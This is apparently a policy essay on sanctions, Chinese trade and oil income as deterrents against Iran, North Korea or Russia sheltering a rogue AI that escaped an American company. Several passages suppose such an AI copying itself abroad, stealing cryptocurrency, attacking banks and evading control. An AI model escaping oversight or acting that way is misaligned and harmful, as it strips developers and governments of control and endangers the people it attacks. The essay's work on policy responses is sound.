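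Sanctioning Chinese banks carries risks that sanctioning a small Turkish bank does not, including a wider dispute with China. President Trump was due to receive Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that such sanctions could endanger the extension of a deal that kept Chinese rare earths flowing and capped American tariffs. Former ambassador Edgard Kagan said in *The U.S. declared an ‘onslaught’ on Iran. China’s banks got a pass* (Tang and Amiri, 2026) that the August announcement had carefully avoided specifics about China that might disrupt the summit. Bessent gave a broader reason. Asked why he was not imposing secondary sanctions on Iran's trading partners, he replied, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?"

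Waiting also has a tactical purpose. Bessent said he wanted to give countries a chance to move away from Iran before he punished them, and marginal deterrence requires holding a penalty in reserve. But people stop believing threats that are never carried out. Iran's parliamentary speaker, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, claimed in August that the country's trading partners were ignoring the American statements. Sanctions experts in Washington told Raufoglu, in *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?*, that the campaign could work only if the administration acted on its threats.

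### Whether a rogue AI would change this

A government imposes a penalty that harms its own interests when it expects to prevent greater harm. A hosted rogue AI could greatly raise the expected harm, particularly if it were attacking banks or hospitals abroad, while sanctioning a major Chinese bank would do the United States the same damage as before.

The events of 2026 suggest that even grave provocation may not lead Washington to punish the large Chinese banks. Iran's attacks and threats had nearly stopped traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil, and the United States was blockading Iran's ports, but Washington still spared the banks. It seems unlikely to punish them over an AI that has not yet hurt anyone.

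On the other hand, much of the American restraint came from the expectation that China would resist. Sun Yun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Tang and Amiri that Beijing would not help to destroy Iran's economy and bring down its government, but could cooperate on pressure for limited concessions. A demand that Iran shut down one dangerous computer system is limited in this way, and the system might threaten China as well. If Beijing agreed, Washington could get much of the effect of bank sanctions without a quarrel with China. Shared alarm about the system would help less with oil prices, because taking Russian oil off the market raises fuel prices whatever the reason.

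Existing legal authority would be enough, at least for Iran. A foreign company that sold servers to an Iranian host, or a cryptocurrency exchange that handled the AI's earnings, might already face secondary sanctions under the August measures on technology and digital assets. Speed is a harder problem, because sanctions usually take months to reduce a government's income, and an AI could copy itself elsewhere in that time.

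Proof that a state was hosting a rogue AI would probably bring quick penalties on chip brokers, shipping firms and small banks. The United States would probably accept a financial break with China only after the AI had done serious damage outside the host country, and perhaps not even then.

### Relief as something to lose

A government can lose sanctions relief it has not yet received. Suppose sanctions cost a country $50 billion a year and its leaders see a 10% chance that a deal will soon end them. An act that eliminates that chance costs the country about $5 billion a year in expectation, even if nobody imposes a new penalty.

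North Korea clearly wanted sanctions relief in February 2019, when Kim Jong Un met Trump in Hanoi and offered to close the Yongbyon nuclear complex in return for an end to the UN sanctions of 2016 and 2017 that affected civilian trade. Trump refused. Relief is probably worth less to Kim now that Russia supplies fuel and pays for North Korean arms and soldiers. In September 2025 North Korean state media quoted him as saying he saw no reason to avoid talks if Washington dropped its demand for denuclearisation, but would not trade his nuclear weapons for an end to sanctions.

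Trump appealed in November 2026 for another meeting with Kim. A meeting could lead to an offer of sanctions relief, though Kim might value American acceptance of North Korea as a nuclear power more than extra exports. An American president could also deliver UN relief fairly easily if Britain and France agreed, because China and Russia proposed lifting some of the sanctions in 2019. Sheltering an AI that had escaped from an American company would put these prospects at risk.

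Russia's prospects depend more on Europe. An American draft peace plan that leaked in November 2025 proposed lifting sanctions on Russia in stages and inviting it back into the G8 group of leading economies, but restoring all sanctions if it invaded Ukraine again. However, the US cannot release most of Russia's frozen reserves, because they are held in Belgium. In December 2025 the EU changed the legal basis of the freeze so that extending it no longer required a unanimous vote every six months. By hosting a rogue AI, Russia could therefore lose much of the European relief it hopes for, even if it stayed on good terms with the White House.

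The prospect of relief can also give a government a reason to shelter a rogue AI, because it might offer to remove the AI in exchange for relief. Cha saw a similar tactic in North Korea's provocations. Iran obtained a generous American offer in June 2026 while it was obstructing the Strait of Hormuz. A rogue AI would be a poorer bargaining chip than a strait, because the other side could not be sure that the host had handed over every copy.

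### The Iranian oil licence of June 2026

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June, after more than three months of war. Axios' *READ* (2026) transcribes the text, which an American official read to reporters. The two countries declared the war over and gave themselves 60 days, with a possible extension, to negotiate a final deal. Iran agreed to restore safe passage through the strait and reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. The United States promised to start lifting its blockade, make Iran's frozen funds available, and waive sanctions on Iranian oil and related banking and insurance. It also promised not to impose new sanctions during the talks.

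A final deal would have brought Iran much more. Washington would have ended all its sanctions, along with those of the UN, on an agreed schedule. It would also have worked with regional partners on a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion, most of Iran's annual output. Nobody had settled who would pay for the plan, and American officials insisted that the money depended on Iran's conduct. *Trump, Pezeshkian Sign Deal Aimed At Ending Iran War* quotes one of them as saying the Iranians had conceded "they wouldn't get any money unless they performed".

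OFAC signed *General License X*, the oil waiver, on 21 June and published it the next day. Until 21 August, it allowed anyone subject to American law to take part in producing, shipping and selling Iranian oil, including importing it into the United States and paying Iran in dollars. Bracewell (2026), a law firm, called it the first broad authorisation of such trade since the 1970s.

The licence was worth less in practice than its wording suggested. Akin's *New General License for Iranian-Origin Oil Exports Is First Step* (2026) warned clients that European, British and Swiss sanctions still applied, which mattered because London insurers cover much of the world's shipping. Many of the tankers Iran had been using were also under those sanctions. Few companies would invest in an oilfield on such terms, and Akin thought the most realistic business in the two months available was in oil already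 on board ships.

On 7 July attackers struck three ships in or near the strait. Washington blamed Iran and revoked the licence the same day, 15 days after publishing it, and American forces began strikes on Iran within hours. OFAC's *General License X1* (2026) banned new purchases at once and gave traders until 17 July to finish existing deals. Until then, any payment to a sanctioned Iranian seller had to go into a blocked account in the United States, where the seller could not use it.

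The Iranian Foreign Ministry called the revocation a gross violation of Article 10 of the memorandum and further evidence of American "unreliability", according to Sputnik's *Iran Condemns US for Revoking Its License for Oil Sale* (2026). Article 10 promises waivers "until the termination of sanctions", with no exception for bad conduct, but another article required Iran to do its best to keep commercial ships safe. An American official told AFP, in a report that Gulf Times carried, that the agreement was "entirely performance-based" and that American negotiators were still working in good faith.

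### The assurance problem

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat has to come with a promise. A gunman who says "one more step and I shoot" must also convince the other person that he will not shoot if they stop. Without this promise, called an assurance, even a strong threat fails because the target expects to be punished whatever it does.

The political scientist Reid Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* (2025) that steps that make a threat more believable can make the assurance of relief less so. A president who wants to look determined may denounce the other government as criminal and ask Congress to write sanctions into law, but both make the sanctions harder to lift later. Bessent's language in November had this weakness. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Iranian "Oil Trustees" Accused of Pocketing Regime Oil Revenue* (2026) quotes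 him as saying of Iran's government that "The ship is sinking". An Iranian official could easily have concluded that Washington wanted the government to collapse and would not reward a change in policy.

The same point applies to R in the rule for hosting. Let D be the value of full relief to a government, a its chance of getting relief if it refuses the AI, and b its chance if it hosts the AI and other states find out. Then

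R = D(a − b)

R is zero when a and b are equal, because the government either thinks relief will never come or expects it whatever it does. The prospect of relief can deter the government only to the extent that it thinks its own conduct affects whether relief comes.

### What the revocation taught Iran

The pessimistic interpretation is that Iran learned to expect nothing. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. In 2026 the best oil licence in decades lasted 15 days. The earlier waiver for oil at sea had come during the fighting, when Washington was worried about fuel prices. An Iranian official could reasonably infer that relief depended more on the oil market than on Iran's behaviour.

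The opposite interpretation is that the licence worked as a conditional promise should. Washington issued it within five days of the signing and withdrew it only after the attacks on ships. On this view, Iran learned that relief arrives quickly but that misconduct ends it. A government that believed this would be more careful about hosting a rogue AI.

The invented figures below show how much the choice between these interpretations matters. D is 100 and, as in the earlier example, the chance of exposure is 0.5.

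| What Iran believes | a | b | R | Expected cost of losing relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | 0.12 | 0.02 | 10 | 5 |
| Relief is worth little | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 | 1 |
| Relief follows conduct | 0.20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Almost all of the change comes from a, the chance of relief for a government that behaves well. Revoking a licence after an attack can lower b, the chance for a government that does not, but b was small to begin with. To raise a, Washington would have to keep relief in place through a long period of good conduct, and 15 days is too short to prove much. After 2018, the pessimistic interpretation is probably more persuasive in Tehran, though we cannot tell from either side's public statements what Iranian leaders privately concluded.

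The attacks of 7 July came before Washington revoked the licence, which limits how much the revocation can explain. If Iran's leaders ordered the attacks, they risked the licence, presumably because they cared more about controlling the strait. But they may have expected the Americans to overlook the attacks, or local commanders may have acted without permission. Even if the leaders knowingly gave up the licence, they would not necessarily give up relief for a rogue AI. The strait is Iran's main source of leverage over the world economy, while an escaped AI would be an untested asset that might turn on its host.

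Relief can discourage hosting only if Iran knows that it would lose the relief by hosting. The June memorandum dealt with shipping, sanctions, reconstruction and nuclear material, and did not mention AI. Iranian officials could guess that sheltering a rogue AI would wreck any later deal, but nobody has promised them anything for turning one away. The lack of stated terms also affects a government that discovers a rogue AI already running on its computers. If its officials expect Washington to accuse them of hosting as soon as they report it, they have a reason to keep quiet and let it run, which would make them real hosts.

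## Trade with China and whether Beijing would cut it

China accounted for 98.2% of North Korea's official trade in 2025, according to KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, in The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026). Iran and Russia have more trading partners, but both rely on China for machinery and electronics that few other countries will sell them. The rule for hosting includes these goods in lost trade (T), along with China's oil purchases. How much they add to T depends on how badly a government would miss them and how likely Beijing is to cut them off.

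### What North Korea gets from China

Chinese customs recorded $2.74 billion of trade with North Korea in 2025 and $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026). At that pace, trade in 2026 will exceed the $2.79 billion of 2019, the last year before the pandemic. Monthly trade rose from $238 million in August to $299 million in September, according to Sokolin's *North Korea-China trade soared to $300M last month ahead of bridge opening* (2026). It fell to $254 million in October, even though a large road bridge over the Yalu River opened that month after standing idle for 12 years (Sokolin, *North Korea's trade with China slumps despite new bridge opening*, 2026). Swings of this size are normal and do not suggest that Beijing was applying pressure.

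North Korea buys nearly four times as much from China as it sells there. Its main official exports to China include wigs, false eyelashes and minerals. In October it imported $206.5 million of Chinese goods, led by fabrics at $15.4 million and soybean oil at $12.8 million, according to Sokolin's *Fabrics and human wigs drive North Korea-China trade in October* (2026).

Crude oil, the most important import, is missing from these figures. China stopped publishing its crude exports to North Korea in 2014, and KOTRA's totals are higher than those of Chinese customs partly because they include an estimate for crude. The oil runs through a pipeline from the Chinese city of Dandong to a refinery just across the border. Outside estimates put the flow at around half a million tonnes a year, close to the UN limit. North Korea produces almost no oil, and the army, the farms and the trucks that move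 food to the cities need fuel.

Sokolin's *North Korea boosts exports linked to steelmaking, fuel imports from China* (2026) reports that North Korea also bought more refined fuel from China in September. South Korea's intelligence service believes that China and Russia together supplied more than seven times the UN limit in 2025, which would be over 3.5 million barrels, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026).

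Chinese food shipments matter less to North Korea than people often assume. China shipped 47,900 tonnes of wheat flour between January and October, 40% more than a year earlier. That is about 1% of North Korea's annual grain harvest, which South Korea estimates at nearly 5 million tonnes. Losing the flour would spoil Kim Jong Un's campaign to get people eating more bread and noodles, but it would not cause a famine. Cooking oil and fertiliser would be harder to replace, and a fertiliser shortage would also reduce the next harvest.

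Most machinery sales to North Korea are already illegal under the UN resolution of December 2017, which bans sales of industrial machinery, electrical equipment and vehicles. Lim Soo-ho, an analyst at a think tank run by South Korea's spy agency, says in Newsday's *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit* (2026) that these restrictions remain a major obstacle to growth. Yet Chinese phones and cars are everywhere in Pyongyang, according to recent visitors cited by AsiaOne, so China could do real damage just by enforcing the ban. The ban also covers computers, so a Chinese company that sold servers for a hosted AI would already be breaking it.

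North Korea has survived losing most of this trade once before. It shut its borders in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19, and by 2021 its trade with China had fallen to $682 million, according to KOTRA figures in asiae.co.kr's *North Korea's Foreign Trade Shrinks... $713 Million, Down 17% Last Year*. That is less than a quarter of the 2025 level on the same measure. Kim admitted that the food situation was "tense", but there was no visible threat to his rule.

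This is the best evidence for the view that Pyongyang has little to lose even in China, but it has two weaknesses. Kim chose the closure himself and could end it whenever he liked, but he could not end a Chinese embargo. KOTRA also assumed in its estimates that crude oil kept flowing throughout, and nobody knows how long the government could manage without it.

### Why stolen money is a poor substitute

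Customs data leave out some of North Korea's income. The largest single source was the theft of more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, which the FBI blamed on a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The theft was worth roughly two years of trade with China, which comes to about $3.05 billion a year at October's rate.

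North Korea will not get the whole sum. Cryptocurrency platforms froze $2.7 billion, of which American prosecutors have seized or restrained more than $1.2 billion, according to Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026). The remaining $3.6 billion equals about 14 months of trade, and launderers take a share of it. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands its loot to Chinese criminal groups for a lump sum or a percentage.

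Even so, the stolen money is a large sum for such a small economy, and it makes Chinese trade look less important than it is. In 2025 North Korea imported $2.19 billion more than it exported. Theft presumably paid for part of that gap, along with arms sales to Russia and the wages of workers abroad. The stolen money largely pays for Chinese goods, so if China stopped selling them, Pyongyang would be left with unspent cash and fewer goods to buy.

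North Korea could in principle buy from countries other than China. But fuel, fertiliser and cooking oil are needed every week and are heavy and cheap for their weight, so they have to arrive by pipeline, rail, road or ship. North Korea's border with China is about 1,350 kilometres long and has many crossings. Its border with Russia is about 17 kilometres long, and its border with South Korea is closed to trade. Ships can reach its ports, but satellites can follow them, other navies can stop some of them, and any seller has to be willing to break UN sanctions. A large enough premium would attract some smugglers, but smuggling would be a slow and expensive way to supply 26 million people.

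This also affects the benefit of hosting (V). Stealing cryptocurrency is one of the most obvious services a rogue AI could offer Pyongyang, and North Korean hackers are already very good at it. The analysis firm Chainalysis puts losses from suspected North Korean hacks since 2021 at more than $13 billion. An AI might steal more, but it could not replace the pipeline, and it might have trouble turning the stolen cryptocurrency into goods if China's police went after the launderers.

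### What Russia can replace

Russia is the only country that might make up for a Chinese cut-off. It has sent North Korea fuel, food, money and military equipment in return for shells, missiles and soldiers for its war in Ukraine. Joung Eun-lee of the Korea Institute for National Unification, a state research body in Seoul, told AsiaOne that Russia supplies important goods such as refined petroleum and medicines, while China can supply nearly everything else.

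Russia could in principle supply all of North Korea's oil, since North Korea probably consumes less crude and refined product in a year than Russia pumps in a day or two. Delivery would be difficult because no pipeline crosses the border between them. North Korea has a second refinery, near the port of Rason, which the Soviet Union helped build to process Soviet crude, but it has stood mostly idle since the 1990s. Restarting it might take longer than North Korea could last without fuel.

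Russia had its own fuel shortage in 2026. Ukrainian drones damaged so many refineries that Moscow banned exports of diesel and petrol and bought more than 176,000 tonnes of petroleum products from South Korean ports in July and August. The figures come from Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, in MarineLink's *Russia Imports Petroleum Products From South Korea to Ease Fuel Crises* (2026). Earlier Russian export bans exempted fuel sold under agreements between governments, so deliveries to Pyongyang may have continued, but they would now leave less fuel for Russian drivers and the Russian army.

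Other trade with Russia is small. A road bridge to Russia opened in September 2026, but satellite images showed only a handful of vehicles on it, while dozens of trucks queued at the new bridge to China. The 98% figure exaggerates China's dominance because official statistics leave out arms shipments and military aid. Russian help has probably weakened China's leverage over fuel, but much less so over everything else.

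Kim seems to doubt that Russian help will last. After years of favouring Moscow, he met Xi Jinping in Pyongyang in June 2026 and again in Beijing on 1 December. Lim told Newsday that North Korea does not know what its relations with Russia will be like after the war, and that only China can provide the safety net it needs. If North Korea angered China after Russia had stopped buying North Korean shells, Russia would have less reason to rescue it.

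### Chinese goods in Russia and Iran

Russia's trade with China is about eighty times as large as North Korea's. China sold Russia roughly $115 billion of goods in 2024, including cars, phones and clothing that Western companies used to supply. The goods that matter most to the government, machine tools and microelectronics, are a much smaller part of the trade. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, said in 2024 that China provided about 70% of Russia's imported machine tools and 90% of its imported microelectronics. Russia needs the machine tools to make artillery barrels and missile parts. Its own factories can produce only the kinds of chips that were advanced about twenty years ago.

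Payments are another weak point. Since American sanctions stopped dollar and euro trading on the Moscow Exchange in June 2024, the yuan has been the main foreign currency there. The same year, many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments because they feared secondary sanctions, though Beijing had not ordered them to. Russian importers turned to small regional banks and middlemen, who charged for the service. This made trade slower and more expensive, but Chinese exports to Russia still grew slightly that year.

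Iran buys much less from China, whose recorded exports to it were about $8.9 billion in 2024, mostly machinery, electronics, vehicles and parts. Iranian car plants assemble Chinese models from kits, and Iranian drones contain Chinese engines and electronics. Some of the most sensitive shipments are chemicals, including about 1,000 tonnes of sodium perchlorate that Iranian ships carried from China in early 2025. Iran can turn it into solid fuel for missiles. China does not admit to arming Iran, and many such goods have civilian uses, so Beijing can let the trade continue without defending it in public.

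The war has changed this trade in ways that are hard to measure. The American blockade cut off the ports where most Chinese goods used to arrive, so goods now have to come by road, by air or on a railway through Central Asia. Much of the trade that Iran lost with the United Arab Emirates was also in Chinese goods, resold by merchants in Dubai. Iran probably gets less from China than it did in 2024 but would have more trouble finding another supplier. It is trying to acquire oil terminals in Chinese ports, according to International Business Times' *Iran Reportedly Buying Oil Facilities in China to Bypass U.S. Sanctions* (2026). These would be under the jurisdiction of Chinese courts and police.

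China could also restrict the AI's supply of chips. American export controls leave Chinese firms such as Huawei as the main legal source of advanced AI chips for two of the three countries, while the UN ban makes such sales to North Korea illegal. If Beijing stopped its firms' sales and went after chip smugglers, it would limit how large a hosted AI could grow, with little effect on ordinary trade. Machines already in place would keep running until they broke down.

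### How China enforced sanctions in 2017 and 2018

China has punished North Korea severely before. In February 2017 it suspended coal purchases, and between August and December it voted for three UN resolutions that banned most North Korean exports. According to Chinese customs, trade between the two countries fell from $5.06 billion in 2017 to $2.43 billion in 2018. Chinese purchases from North Korea dropped by 88%, to $213 million, and Chinese sales fell by a third, to $2.22 billion.

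North Korea's total exports fell from $1.77 billion in 2017 to $278 million in 2019, as asiae.co.kr's *North Korea's Exports Hit Five-Year High Last Year at $360 Million* shows, and were still only $469 million in 2025. Sanctions had been in place for eleven years when the steepest fall began. North Korea therefore still had exports to lose in 2016, though many people thought sanctions had reached saturation by then.

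China had several reasons to act in 2017. North Korea carried out a large nuclear test on the day Xi opened a summit of emerging powers in Xiamen. President Trump was threatening war, and Washington had sanctioned a small Chinese bank and hinted at more sanctions. It is impossible to say which reason mattered most. If Pyongyang hosted an AI, none of these pressures would necessarily recur, though the threat of war could.

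China cut its imports from North Korea, which deprived Pyongyang of income, but it kept supplying crude oil. Stopping the oil would have done the most damage. The only known stoppage was in early 2003, when the pipeline reportedly shut for about three days. China blamed a technical fault. Many analysts took the stoppage as a warning, and North Korea attended talks in Beijing a few weeks later, although other pressures could explain its decision to attend.

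China began to relax its strict enforcement soon after Kim visited Beijing in March 2018, his first known foreign trip as leader. By 2025 North Korea was exporting 1.5 million tonnes of banned coal a year, according to South Korean intelligence. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that a human rights group in Seoul traced some of the trade to a shipping network running through China and Russia. UN rules required countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019, but MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) has a chapter on those still in China.

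At the December 2026 summit, Xi promised Kim more trade and cross-border construction. He said Chinese support for Kim's leadership "will remain unchanged", according to Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026). The Korea Times noted in *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026) that neither country's state media mentioned the nuclear programme.

The relaxation suggests that Chinese anger passes within a year or so, which makes punishment less of a deterrent to hosting. But it has also given North Korea back some of what it lost, and the risk that China would take this away again is a reason not to host.

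### China's position on uncontrolled AI

Chinese officials have publicly treated loss of control over AI as a serious risk for several years. China signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including problems of control. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced a month earlier, calls for AI to remain under human control. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, describes future systems that might copy themselves, acquire outside resources and try to take control from people, a description close to the definition of a rogue AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. A second version of the framework, in September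 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

These documents set out what China wants developers and regulators to do, but none commits China to act against a foreign government that shelters such a system. China also generally opposes sanctions without a Security Council vote, and it would probably point out that the United States had let the AI escape.

The United States and China do not appear to have reached any public agreement in 2025 or 2026 on a rogue AI in a third country. The nearest official statement is a narrower one from November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

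Unofficial talks have gone further. Brookings, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Chan proposes in *AI risks from non-state actors* that the two governments share information about dangerous users and set up emergency hotlines, partly to clear up confusion if someone disguises an attack as coming from the other country. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese participants, replied that cooperation was "not only necessary but achievable" if it began with small, specific tasks.

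The hotline was proposed for dealing with terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. They are an easier case because neither government has a treaty with them, but the hotline would be useful for a hosted AI too. One of North Korea's two known internet connections runs through the state company China Unicom, so an attack by an AI in Pyongyang could easily look Chinese. Beijing would then have a strong reason to show Washington where the attack came from, and perhaps to cut the connection.

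### Whether Beijing would act

A rogue AI in North Korea would endanger China in a way that North Korean nuclear weapons mostly do not. Kim controls the weapons and has no reason to fire them at his main supplier, but a rogue AI is by definition outside anyone's control. Whatever Kim had promised, it might attack Chinese banks, copy itself onto Chinese servers or steal Chinese computing power. The Communist Party has spent decades trying to control everything on China's networks. Participants in a RAND exercise on a rogue AI crisis wanted Chinese cooperation, and China might have offered some for these reasons.

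Pyongyang would try to calm these fears. It could tell Beijing that the AI would leave Chinese computers alone and steal only from Americans, South Koreans and cryptocurrency exchanges. If the AI kept to that for six months, Chinese officials might decide to tolerate it, much as they have tolerated North Korean hackers.

Beijing's greatest worry on the peninsula is that North Korea will collapse. Analysts often sum up its priorities as no war, no instability and no nuclear weapons, in that order. Collapse could send refugees into northeastern China, leave nuclear weapons unguarded and bring American troops to the Yalu. China is therefore unlikely to stop crude oil shipments for more than a few days, since a longer cutoff is the measure most likely to bring down the North Korean government. Losing the trade itself would cost China little. China's goods trade totaled 44.81 trillion yuan in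 the first ten months of 2026, according to a Korean-language report by the Chinese state broadcaster CRI (2026), and North Korea accounts for about 0.04% of that.

China might also want the AI for itself. A system that had escaped from a leading American company could be more capable than anything Chinese companies had, and Beijing could demand a copy as a condition of continued trade. Some officials would surely see an opportunity, while others would doubt that China could control an AI that its own developer could not. If China took a copy, it would have much less reason to expose North Korea, and Washington might never hear about the AI from Chinese sources.

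China would most likely respond in private and stop short of cutting off trade. Chinese diplomats would ask Kim to shut the AI down or hand it over. If he refused, China might delay trucks at the Yalu bridges, start enforcing the ban on machinery, and disrupt North Korea's internet connection. It can do all of this without admitting that it is punishing an ally. China would go further if the AI had already damaged something in China, or if the United States was preparing to bomb the data centre and cutting fuel supplies looked like the way to prevent a war.

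A rough calculation shows why the doubt about China matters. Suppose Kim sees a one-in-five chance that China will halve its trade for a year if other states discover the AI. On $3 billion of trade, the expected loss is $300 million, less than a tenth of what remained from the Binance theft. An AI that could pull off one more theft like it would easily be worth the risk. These numbers are guesses, and dollar values are a poor measure of fuel's importance, but the calculation shows that Chinese trade deters Pyongyang only if Kim believes Beijing would act or fears losing Chinese crude oil. He has some reason to fear that, given the 2003 pipeline shutdown, but he also knows that China has never kept the pipeline shut for long.

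Russia has less to fear from Beijing. In July 2025 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, reportedly told the EU's top diplomat that China could not accept a Russian defeat in Ukraine, because the United States would then turn its full attention to China. A government that thinks this way will not stop selling Russia machine tools over an AI unless the AI has attacked China. But it might refuse to sell servers for the project, and Chinese banks might again become wary of Russian business without orders from Beijing, so Moscow would risk delays and higher prices.

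Iran is more exposed to a Chinese trade cutoff than North Korea or Russia. China has a defence treaty with North Korea and regards Russia as its most important partner, but it gave Iran little beyond diplomatic support and trade in the 2026 war. It also sells far more to the Arab states of the Gulf than to Iran, and those states would be among the first to demand action. But the blockade has already stopped much of the trade that China could threaten to cut.

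## Oil income and the buyers in China and India

Before the 2026 war, China was almost the only buyer of Iranian crude oil. Russia has more customers, but China and India together paid for nearly three quarters of its fossil fuel exports in October 2026. If either country stopped buying because the seller was hosting a rogue AI, the seller's loss would be part of T, the term for lost trade and oil income in the rule for hosting. The size of that loss depends on how much of the price reaches the seller and whether anyone else would buy the oil.

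### How sanctioned oil earns money

A sanctioned seller's usable income, Y, is roughly

Y = Q × (B − d − c) × r

Q is the number of barrels, and B is the price of a benchmark crude such as Brent, from the North Sea. Buyers demand a discount, d, partly for the legal risk. The costs, c, are freight, insurance and middlemen. The seller can freely use only a share, r, of what remains, because some of the money gets stuck in foreign banks.

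According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran shipped 70 million barrels of oil during US truce*, tankers carrying Iranian oil to China usually sail to waters off Malaysia, about halfway there, and pump their cargo into other ships. Those ships carry it to small private Chinese refineries known as teapots. The transfer hides the oil's origin but adds the cost of a second ship and more intermediaries. International Business Times cites leaked Iranian oil ministry documents about the terminals Iran wants to acquire in China, which would let it sell oil there without these transfers.

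The usable share of oil income can fall suddenly. When Washington tightened sanctions on Iran in 2019, about $7 billion of Iranian oil money became stuck in South Korean banks. In 2023 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, complained that Russia had billions of rupees in Indian banks that it could not use. Money in a Chinese bank is more useful, because Iran and Russia both buy so much from China.

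Discounts change with the market as well as with sanctions. In July 2026 Iranian Light sold for $2–3 a barrel less than Brent, while competing grades sold for $5–8 less, according to IranOilGas Network's *Iran's oil sales slow*. Iranian oil therefore cost more than oil that carried no legal risk, and Chinese refiners turned to the cheaper grades.

### What losing the largest buyer would cost

Iran exported almost no crude in late 2026, so a worked example has to assume that the blockade has ended and sales have returned to their prewar level. Estimates of that level differ. *The US Blockade of Iran Holds*, by the economist Brooks (2026), puts it at nearly 2 million barrels a day. A figure for sales to China from United Against Nuclear Iran, an American advocacy group, works out at about 1.7 million.

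The lower figure comes to 620 million barrels a year. Brent was at $92.77 on 11 November, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Rebounds After Iran Denies Any Peace Negotiations* (2026), and the example rounds this down to $90. The discount of $5, the costs of $10 and the usable share of 70% are assumptions.

620 million × ($90 − $5 − $10) × 0.7 ≈ $33 billion

Russia's income is easier to estimate. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that Russia exported 5.33 million barrels of crude a day in October, or 165 million over the month. gCaptain's *Russia Oil Revenues Hit Five-Month High on Crude Rally, IEA Says* (2026) reports that producers earned almost $21.2 billion from crude and refined fuels, more than 80% of it from crude. That implies a little over $100 a barrel for crude, after the discount. The government took about $10 billion of the total in taxes, after subsidies to the industry.

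The share of budget revenue that a government would lose with its largest buyer is roughly

b × s × (1 − q)

where b is the share of revenue that comes from oil and gas, s is the buyer's share of sales, and q is the part of the lost sales that other customers would take. For Russia b is about a fifth. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, reports that China spent €10.7 billion on Russian fossil fuels that month and India €6.4 billion, both records. Those sums are 46% and 27% of Russia's fossil fuel export income. For Iran, b is uncertain because its official and market exchange rates are so far apart. The table assumes a third.

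| | Iran, without the blockade | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas as a share of budget revenue | 33% (assumed) | 20% |
| China's share of sales | 95% (assumed) | 46% |
| Revenue lost in a year if nobody else buys the oil | 32% | 9% |
| Revenue lost if others buy half of it at the same price | 16% | 5% |

The last row is optimistic because new customers would want a bigger discount and existing ones would soon ask for the same. An extra $10 off every barrel of crude it exports would cost Russia about $19.5 billion a year, even if it sold as much as before.

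Russia has recently absorbed a loss of similar size. Its oil and gas revenue fell by 17.2% in the first nine months of 2026, but total budget revenue rose by 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Russia’s Oil and Gas Revenue Fell 17.2% in January-September* (2026). Taxes on the rest of the economy made up the difference, including a value-added tax that the government raised to 22% in January. Iran could not replace a third of its revenue this way, especially in wartime.

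### Iranian exports under the blockade

The US Navy began blocking ships to and from Iranian ports in April 2026, about six weeks after the war started. The United States lifted the blockade under the June agreement and restored it on 14 July. The Jerusalem Post reports that American forces had by then turned back more than 140 ships and disabled nine that did not comply.

Iran used the pause to ship roughly 70 million barrels between mid-June and mid-July, worth an estimated $5–6 billion. About 50 million of them left in the second half of June. Charlie Brown, an analyst at United Against Nuclear Iran, thought that without the pause "the pinch would likely have hit about now". Instead Iran had a large stock of oil close to China, which could bring in money for months after the blockade returned.

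The stock gradually ran down. Traders told Liu and Chen (2026), in *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*, that Iran was offering less crude in August and that its price had jumped. By 9 September exports had fallen by 85%, according to Israel National News' *Iran’s oil lifeline is collapsing as exports plunge 85%* (2026). A week later Hilotin (2026), in *Iran oil exports 'near zero' as US blockade reshapes Gulf trade*, described exports as close to zero.

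Iranian officials dispute this. In PressTV's *Minister* (2026), the petroleum minister, Mohsen Paknejad, said exports had continued without interruption during the "40-day war". That could be true, because those 40 days ended shortly before the blockade began. PressTV's *Iran’s oil sales to China hold steady despite US economic war* (2026) reported in late August that sales to China had been largely steady over the year. This could also be partly true, since refineries in China can keep receiving oil from tankers at sea long after loading has stopped in Iran.

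Brooks checks the Iranian claims against China's import figures. China imported about 12 million barrels a day before the war and about 10 million in October, a drop almost exactly equal to what Iran used to sell. This suggests that little Iranian oil was reaching China, but China also lost other Gulf supplies during the war, and it may have used its reserves or needed less oil. The shipping reports strengthen the evidence, since they also indicate that very little Iranian oil was getting out.

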